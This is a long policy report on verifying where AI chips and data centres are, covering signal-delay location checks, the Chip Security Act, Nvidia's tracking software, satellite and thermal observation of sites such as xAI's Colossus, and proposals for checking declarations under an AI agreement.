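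Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, inspect stickers for tampering, and check the people they meet against credentials sent in advance. They suggest screening the equipment by serial number, then using cryptographic attestation, in which a chip that is switched on proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

Inspectors also need to know how many chips should be at a site. The Commerce Department's files show how many chips an exporter has shipped over time, but not how many are there today. Its record-keeping rules do not generally require owners to keep inventory logs, although data centres in one special export programme must keep them and report twice a year.

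Even a thorough inspection covers only one day. The owner can bring real chips in from another site the night before, or move them out the next morning. The manufacturer's audit and the government's inspection took place months apart, but if both relied on appearance, the same replicas could have passed both.

### Measuring distance by reply time

Researchers have therefore proposed verifying location through the chips themselves, which would make it harder for owners to lie. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne from the institute IAPS, made an early case for this and judged signal delay the most promising method.

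A trusted computer called a landmark server, at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. If T is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled, the distance d from the server to the chip satisfies

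d ≤ vT / 2.

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. Light in glass fibre is about a third slower, which would reduce the limit to about 200 kilometres. The 300-kilometre limit is safer to enforce, because radio signals can travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

An owner can add delay to make a chip look farther from the landmark, but can't make it look closer than it is. A chip 1,000 kilometres away, for example, cannot reply in 2 milliseconds. Secondary radar has the same advantage over AIS.

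The number must be random because, if the owner could predict it, the chip could sign it in advance and a computer near the landmark could return the answer immediately. A computer there without the signed answer cannot shorten the delay by relaying the number, since the message still has to travel to the chip and back.

Signal delay gives only a maximum distance to a chip. Engineers could turn the delays in MH370's satellite signals into rings of possible positions because they knew how much delay the equipment added. A chip's owner may be adding delay deliberately, so the chip could be anywhere within that maximum distance.

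Several landmarks can narrow the area. Suppose two of them are 500 kilometres apart and each receives a reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, a lens-shaped area 100 kilometres wide and about 330 kilometres long. Unlike multilateration, this method does not need synchronised clocks, because each landmark times its own exchange.

Satellite navigation would be a simpler way for a chip to find its position. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that satellite signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and that an attacker can imitate them.

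### Countries near a border are harder

Export rules are mostly about countries, so the circle often need not be small. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply within 12 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,800 kilometres, and so not on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign, to show that the chip is not in China. This is why Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near places with a high risk of smuggling.

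*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that indirect routes and congestion can also slow ordinary internet traffic, which weakens the link between delay and distance. One remedy is to use past measurements to estimate the most likely location from several delays at once. That works well if everyone is honest, but an owner who adds delay can distort the estimate.

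The estimate can also place a chip closer than it is. Suppose a regulator has learned that a 20-millisecond reply usually means a distance of about 1,000 kilometres. An owner with a direct private fibre could get the same reply from a chip 2,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald warn of this kind of evasion. It defeats a rule based on typical traffic, but not one based on the speed of light, which would show only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres.

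A regulator using the strict limit can allow for slow networks by repeating the test. Congestion only adds delay, so one fast reply is enough to pass. Repetition does not help a smuggler, because a distant chip's reply is always late. If a chip at its reported location replies in time on 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row are late is about one in 10 million. Congestion can last, so the attempts should be hours apart.

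A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a late one may mean only that the network is bad.

### If someone extracts the key

The calculation locates whatever holds the secret key. If an owner can copy the key out of a chip, a decoy at the approved site can respond to every signal on time while the chip runs in another country.

According to Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Nvidia did not design its protection for these keys to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They suggest that an attacker might read the keys with focused ion beams or laser microscopes. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to repeat the work 10,000 times unless someone found a flaw common to all of them that was easier to exploit. Governments are therefore more likely than small traders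 to steal keys.

Tee and Happel instead propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program has many parts of the chip try to update a shared counter at once, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. They ran it 480 times in total on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud service. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

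The result concerns only a chip's identity, since small variations in run time could hide large changes in distance. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 4,350 kilometres, roughly the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an attacker might also learn to run the program faster or simulate the chip. They have yet to show that the fingerprints stay the same after a chip has been shipped or heated, or that they remain distinct across many thousands of chips.

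The check also depends on the honesty of whoever controls the landmark servers, since they can report a false delay or move a server without telling the regulator. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

### How far the tests have gone

Developers have demonstrated a basic version of signal-delay verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers on Google's ordinary cloud service, so a full system might not need purpose-built landmark servers everywhere.

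Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald give a measured error in kilometres for the demonstration. The figures of 200 and 300 kilometres for a 2-millisecond reply are calculated from physics and do not show how often a chip in a busy commercial data centre would reply that quickly. A regulator would need results from many sites, including some where testers had secretly moved the chips, before deciding which late replies to investigate.

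Estimates of how soon the method could be ready vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated it highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and estimated that it was two to four years away. IAPS estimated that it could take as little as six months, because the chips already contain the necessary keys. Avellar and Grunewald include it among methods that could be in place within about a year.

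### Chips that never answer

Signal delay can locate a chip only while it is switched on and connected to a network. It could not have located the servers in the Super Micro case while they were on their way to China or supposedly in a warehouse. A regulator could set a deadline for every exported chip's first reply, but a buyer could then claim that construction was late or that the site had no power yet. In a few weeks of such excuses, a smuggler could move $510 million worth of servers, the amount in the indictment.

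A chip that has not replied by the deadline is like a fishing vessel that has stopped transmitting. The chip may be broken, in storage, in a secure data centre with no outside connection, or in China. Someone has to keep a register of the chips that should reply, including those resold several times. CSET recommends giving this job to a single body, such as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

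Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers* reports, citing Reuters, that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to end up in China. A hidden tracker is still a transmitter, but smugglers who don't know it is there have no particular reason to silence it. It also works in transit, when the chip itself cannot reply. Investigators can use trackers only on shipments they already suspect, though, and smugglers who have read about them can search the boxes.

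For chips in storage, Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send specific chips, chosen at random, to the nearest US embassy or trade office. If 5% of an owner's chips are missing, a request for 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056, so removing a few more should be manageable. Like inspectors, embassy staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

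Researchers disagree about how effective signal delay is. Avellar and Grunewald rate both return requests and signal delay "high" for effectiveness, while CSET considers signal delay more robust than inspections by mail.

Replies from chips could also support part of a developer's report. If 50,000 different chips at a declared site reply within 2 milliseconds, and nobody has extracted their keys, the developer has at least 50,000 chips in the area. The replies do not rule out another 50,000 that are offline or made by a manufacturer outside the system. They also do not show who is using the chips. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre could train a model there while every chip passed its location test.

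### The Chip Security Act

Since 2025, US legislators have been trying to require some kind of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act that May, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have required advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. Companies would have had 180 days to comply.

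The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved an amended version of the bill in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that shows whether exported chips have gone to forbidden places. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add the bill and two other export measures to Congress's annual defence bill.

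Support grew in November, after a spy scandal involving a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of working for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last one needed to include all three bills in the defence package (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had yet to release the final package, so location checks were close to becoming law but not yet compulsory.

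### Audits, certificates and replies compared

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft bill: facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chips. The bill therefore does not necessarily require signal delay. In Faisal's account, the measure agreed in December also allows a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

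| Check | What a pass shows | How an owner could defeat it | Works on stored chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company certificate | The company claims the chips are there | False statement | Yes |
| Visual inspection | Objects with the right labels were there that day | Replicas, swapped labels | Yes |
| Inspection with chips switched on | Working chips with the right keys were there that day | Moving the chips afterwards | Yes, if inspectors can power them |
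| Signal delay | Each key is within a known distance now | Extracting keys, controlling a landmark | No |

A company certificate is the weakest of these, because a smuggler will sign one as readily as an honest buyer. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly supplied this kind of assurance. A false certificate can help prosecutors later, but by then the chips may be in China.

Audits are much better if they test the equipment and the owner doesn't know when they will happen. The committee's text mentions only "periodic" audits or inventories. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could prepare for predictable visits. However, the quoted wording doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from choosing random dates.

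It also matters who chooses the method, because a company with something to hide would prefer to file a certificate. If companies could choose freely, the buyers who most need strong checks would tend to get the weakest. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes the bill as letting companies choose, though the Commerce Department could require additional methods. Rehman reads the March 2026 text as leaving the choice to the department.

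CSET nevertheless recommends letting companies test different methods at first, before the government chooses. For the longer term it favours a central signal-delay system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspectors are expensive and the number of chips keeps growing, but a landmark server can check thousands of chips a day. Inspectors can then visit the few sites where chips have stopped replying.

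### Nvidia's position and its own software

Nvidia has gradually moved from denying that its AI chips were being smuggled to selling a partial solution. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

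Nvidia has been less open about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's technical staff had privately said they could do it, and the company's products support his account. He said they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked.

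In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that it could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald write that the location feature uses signal delays between the chips and servers that Nvidia runs, and that it will reportedly appear first on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

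Nvidia launched the software as optional, which limits its value against smuggling because smugglers would not install it. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The requirement gives Nvidia a reason to question a neocloud whose chips stop reporting, but it does not cover other kinds of buyer, and servers still in their boxes cannot run the software.

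It also leaves Nvidia running the landmark servers that check its own customers. Nvidia has better technical knowledge than any regulator, but it loses sales if it finds that a large customer is a front for smugglers. A seller's compliance staff may also have to work against its own leaders, as the Super Micro indictment alleges happened with one of that company's founders. An outside body could reduce both risks by running the servers and receiving the results directly.

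### Objections on security, cost and trust

Chinese authorities have treated location tracking as a security threat. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and argued that building them would be a bad idea.

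Supporters of the bill answer that measuring a reply time requires neither and does not expose the data on the chip. *The Chip Security Act*, by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, goes further and claims that the bill forbids kill switches. But the wording it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring them, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. Any new firmware that handles outside messages also gives attackers another target, so independent security tests would be a sensible condition.

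The technical part of the cost objection is easier to answer with numbers. IAPS estimated that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The upper figure is about 2.5% of the value of the servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025. But these estimates leave out the register of chips and the staff who would investigate late replies, which may be why CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Industry groups wrote to Congress in July 2025 that the requirements were burdensome and asked for a full technical review first.

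Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers in complicated facilities that outsiders cannot easily see into. This is a good objection to a system meant to report each chip's exact position, but a weaker one to a test of whether a chip is within 1,800 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur, which does not depend on the building's layout. The Action Fund says data centres with no outside connection could use on-site audits instead.

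Nvidia's concern about trust is harder to settle. Foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American company or government, and could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The usual reply in 2025 was that Huawei's chips were far behind in quality and quantity, so buyers had little choice. This argument weakens as Chinese chips improve. Some customers might be reassured if a body they also trust ran the landmark servers and collected only each chip's country or region, but nobody has tested how many buyers would switch suppliers.

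## Observing data centres from outside

Checking a chip's location by signal delay works only if the chip replies. But a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and a large one needs cooling equipment, generators and a substation, which people outside the fence can often see. Like a radar echo, these signs do not depend on the owner's cooperation. In 2025, a dispute over air pollution in Memphis, Tennessee, tested how well outsiders could use them to check what officials said about an AI company's site.

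### The gas turbines in Memphis

In June 2024 the local chamber of commerce announced that Elon Musk's company xAI would build a supercomputer in Memphis. xAI soon began installing gas turbines to power the site, which became Colossus 1. *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by Southern Environmental Law Center lawyers who represent opponents of the turbines, reports that the county health department had no permits on file when the lawyers asked in August. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

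Aerial photographs the lawyers obtained that spring showed 35 gas turbines. Days later Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of them were running. The lawyers describe him as speaking for xAI.

Ordinary photographs could not show how many turbines were running, because a turbine looks much the same on or off. The lawyers arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 turbines running. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) puts the number at "nearly all" of the 35.

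A thermal image covers only the moment of the flight, so the mayor could have been right about some other day. But in early May the chamber of commerce announced that xAI would remove some of the turbines. After the lawyers gave notice of a lawsuit in June, xAI removed every turbine without a permit, and in July the county approved 15 turbines. County officials maintained that temporary turbines did not need a permit.

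### The turbines in Southaven

xAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, gets its power from across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The first public sign that turbines were running there came in November 2025, when neighbours complained about the noise.

In late January 2026, journalists flew a drone with a thermal camera over the Southaven plant. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running without permits. Public records showed that at least 18 had run since November. Earlier that month, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had restated its view that such turbines need permits.

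Mississippi's environmental regulator replied that the turbines sat on trailers and were therefore mobile units, temporarily exempt under state law. The EPA referred questions about permits to state and local authorities, and xAI did not respond to Floodlight. The regulator knew that the turbines were running and considered them lawful, so the images did not expose a false statement made to it.

The images also did not stop xAI from expanding the plant. In March the state approved 41 permanent turbines. In April a senator wrote to the EPA asking why it had taken no action, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. By mid-May satellite images showed about 59 turbines, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data centre projects, and none was among the 41 approved.

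The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI argued the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that the US Justice Department sided with the company. On 20 October the judge rejected the department's attempt to block the case, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by the NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice.

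Ten days later the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, reports that she confirmed the NAACP's standing. She also held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

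### What satellite photographs show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares photographs of two sites with what companies and officials said about those sites. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's data centre project, so the study is not a fully independent test of Epoch AI's methods.

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers.

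| Resolution | What an analyst can identify |
|---|---|
| 10 metres (free images) | Site outline, disturbed ground, progress on a large roof |
| 50 centimetres | Data halls, substations, gas turbines, rows of backup generators, cooling towers |
| Better than 30 centimetres | The small fans on air-cooled chillers |

The first site is in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna planned a data centre with 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 it had broken ground. A free image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter, so the statement was accurate.

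On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the building's steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and images from May and June show builders still laying what look like concrete slabs. The steel seems to have neared completion only in late August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

Khazna had also originally said that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April its date for the first phase was December 2026, which fits the images much better. The company was accurate about where it was building and when it started, but too optimistic about its progress. A regulator who relies on a developer's construction schedule should expect similar errors even from companies with nothing to hide.

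At Colossus 1, the author used the photographs to estimate the power supply. The local utility had labelled one substation on an image as a future 150 MW supply. The author saw a second substation of about the same size and inferred that it would also provide 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. The estimate depended on the utility's label, since the photograph alone would not have shown either substation's capacity.

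The study is less reliable about xAI's permits. It says that xAI had permission for 15 turbines in 2024 and that having 35 clearly violated it. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, xAI did not apply for a permit until January 2025 and did not have one until July. Both accounts agree on the number of turbines, but only documents can show how many xAI had permission to run.

A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows 12 turbines at Colossus 1, and the study concludes that xAI was by then obeying its permit. That was true of Colossus 1, but by November xAI was running turbines without permits in Southaven.

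### Limits of the images, and a dispute about their value

Photographs from above cannot show chips, server racks or indoor cooling equipment. Clouds can hide a site for long periods, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. Analysts may also assume that a neighbour's substation serves the data centre, or miss a power plant that is off-site, as at Colossus 2.

Satellite photographs are most useful during construction, when the changes are large and the open foundations may show where the racks will go. Once a site is operating, they may show little except parked cars. The study mainly covers sites of at least 50–100 MW. According to the study, analysts probably could not reliably find even sites this large without knowing where to look, because the buildings can resemble warehouses.

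In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is difficult to work out the number, type or power consumption of the chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, the images cannot show chips directly but can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The main disagreement is therefore about power consumption, and Epoch AI has since published enough estimates to test who was right.

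### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate the size of a data centre. They find sites through news reports, company announcements, other databases and satellite images. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The researchers then look for permits, which may give the number of generators and the planned size of the site. They have no permit to consult if a company installs turbines without applying for one.

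Next they count the cooling units. They used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and number of fans. The calculation is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity the computers use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.

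Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a good test of the model. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, for which the model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit, the towers could handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 MW at the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts for every three gallons a minute.

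Most estimates are less accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. When Epoch AI compared the model with other evidence, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so it may be less accurate for new sites. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

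The model can produce large errors if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although such a building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Heim and Pilz seem to have been too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling, but their pessimism about chips was justified. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from estimates of what the owner had recently bought, then calculates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each one needs. If the owner installed a different chip, that number will be wrong even if the power figure is exact.

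### Colossus 2 and its one gigawatt

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI replied that the site did not have enough cooling to run its 550,000 advertised chips at full power, even in winter. Epoch could see only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. An estimation error of the usual size could not explain the gap, since even doubling the estimate gives only 700 MW.

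By June the images supported the company's figures. Its share sale filing implied about 830 MW for the AI servers, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*. Adding Epoch AI's usual 14% for other computing equipment would give about 946 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's own estimates were about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and 900 MW from the turbines, both within about 10% of that total.

An outside check can therefore support a developer's statement as well as contradict it. The company also had more reason to be careful in the filing than in Musk's announcement, because investors can sue over false statements in a filing.

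### Coverage outside the United States

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave a figure of 44% for September, across 86 sites. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are often online. Epoch AI includes smaller sites in other countries to make the coverage more balanced, but gives no separate percentage for those countries. It warns that many sites below 100 MW could be missing and might together hold a lot of computing power.

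Sites in China can also be observed, though they are harder to study. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and chips that can do as much arithmetic as about 81,000 Nvidia H100s ("H100-equivalents"). The researchers judged that a building was operating when coloured streaks appeared over its cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning. In March 2026 they also saw water vapour above some of the towers on one building, but none above another building that still had a crane over it.

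These signs show that the cooling was on. To estimate the number of chips, the researchers also used company disclosures and a reported figure for how full the area's racks were, so the estimate depends partly on what Chinese companies and officials say.

### How much power a training run needs

If a training run takes C FLOP and lasts t seconds, on chips that draw w watts each and have a peak speed of F FLOP/s and a utilisation of u, the power it needs is

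power = C × w / (F × u × t).

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. This agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 139 MW for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1. Running at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, therefore needs about 32,000 chips and 45 MW. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW over the same period.

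Cooling and other losses typically add 20% to 40% at peak, which raises the larger figure to between 54 and 63 MW. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would therefore need a site near the bottom of the 50–100 MW range that the Federation of American Scientists used as its minimum. A run at the EU threshold would need only 5.4 to 6.3 MW, about 11% to 13% of the power of a 50 MW site.

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The first stage of Colossus 2 had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, which Epoch AI counts as 278,000 H100-equivalents drawing 239 MW. That is 0.86 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with about 2.1 kW for Huawei's chips at Horinger.

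| Chips | Power per H100-equivalent | 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 kW | 4.5 MW | 45 MW |
| Nvidia GB200 | 0.86 kW | 2.8 MW | 28 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 2.1 kW | 6.7 MW | 67 MW |

The table leaves out cooling and assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8 bits could cut the power by up to half. Even with cooling included, a developer with GB200s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a site of less than 40 MW, below the study's minimum. A developer restricted to Huawei's chips would need a site more than twice as large, which would be easier to notice.

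A developer could use a smaller site by training for longer. Taking four times as long cuts the power to a quarter, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on GB200s spread over a year needs about 7 MW. Rivals might release better models in the meantime, but a developer who mainly wants to avoid detection might accept that.

### What a working data centre is working on

An estimate of a site's power gives an upper limit on how much training could have taken place there. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 276,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40% utilisation could complete about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is enough for eight runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the developer could equally have used the site only to answer users' questions during that time.

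Satellite images can miss a change in who uses a data centre. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, one of the world's largest AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, images from June show no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building. Outsiders knew the site had changed users only because of the agreement. Even for Google's Omaha site, where the cooling model worked well, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user with the note "speculative".

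Thermal images have the same limit. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal satellite image of a working data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that mines bitcoin (SatVu, 2025). The heat shows which parts of the site are active, and unlike a drone, a satellite needs no permission to fly over. Rockdale's largest bitcoin mine uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. That is about twice the IT power of Colossus 1, but the mine's machines are built to mine bitcoin and could not train a language model.

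A regulator who wants to know whether a site is training a model therefore needs job records, measurements from inside the building or a witness. Images taken from outside can still show which buildings are large enough to be worth asking about.

### The chances of finding a hidden site

Checking a known site is much easier than finding an undeclared one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has made a special effort to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

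Smaller data centres are harder to identify from their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or hospital, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

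The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres, and its test results are the closest thing to a measured detection rate. The program identified every test site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure is based on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

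False alarms could also be a problem. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings and one hidden data centre, and a program wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary buildings. Inspectors would have about 1,000 buildings to check, even if the program was certain to flag the data centre. Radar satellites looking for ships have an easier task, because most of the sea around a ship is empty.

Electricity records could shorten the list, since data centres, unlike most commercial buildings, draw roughly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also run around the clock. The United States alone has at least 137 bitcoin mines, and a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at 335 to 1,325.

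A site with its own generators would not appear in the grid's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state could power a large cluster in secret. A private company would find this harder. Residents noticed xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven before anyone published an aerial image of them.

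Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less certain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that data centres would be hard to find with outside methods if they were underwater, or otherwise hidden and well guarded. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that a hidden one cannot be ruled out. They do not give a probability of finding one.

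Even the smaller hidden sites could exceed the EU's training compute threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times the threshold, and would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just under ten months. A site with 100,000 could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

Sales records set a separate limit on how much could be hidden. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

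A million H100s in one place would draw about 1.4 GW, and satellites would probably detect a site that large. If the chips were spread over 100 buildings, each building would draw about 14 MW, which is close to the size at which detection starts to fail. Training one model across so many sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to become easier with methods that need less communication.

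## Proposals for checking declarations under an AI agreement

Satellites and thermal cameras can show that a data centre is running but not what its chips are computing. Researchers have therefore designed checks for a future international agreement, under which developers would let outsiders install sensors inside data centres and rerun some of the computations. States have not yet made such an agreement, and most of the technical checks exist only as designs or small experiments.

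### False declarations and missing ones

The July 2025 working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into checking that the computing a developer declares is accurately reported and within the rules, and checking that the developer has not left anything out. If both checks pass, all of the developer's computing complies.

| What the inspector checks | How a developer could cheat |
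|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | Reporting a smaller training run than the real one |
| Declared work obeys the rules | Declaring a model honestly and hoping nobody notices that it lacks a required approval |
| Declared sites did no other large work | Training a second model on chips declared as idle |
| No large undeclared sites exist | Training in a building, or part of a building, that nobody declared |

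A developer might declare a false compute total, much as a tanker broadcasts a false position, or might leave a site undeclared, like a fishing vessel that never carried AIS. A check designed to catch one of these problems will usually miss the other.

The working paper covers only large uses, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The proposed methods rely on sampling and approximate measurement, so they may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. A developer might also hide half of a banned run at a declared site and half at a secret one, with each half too small to count as large. The paper suggests setting the threshold for each check at half the level the agreement forbids.

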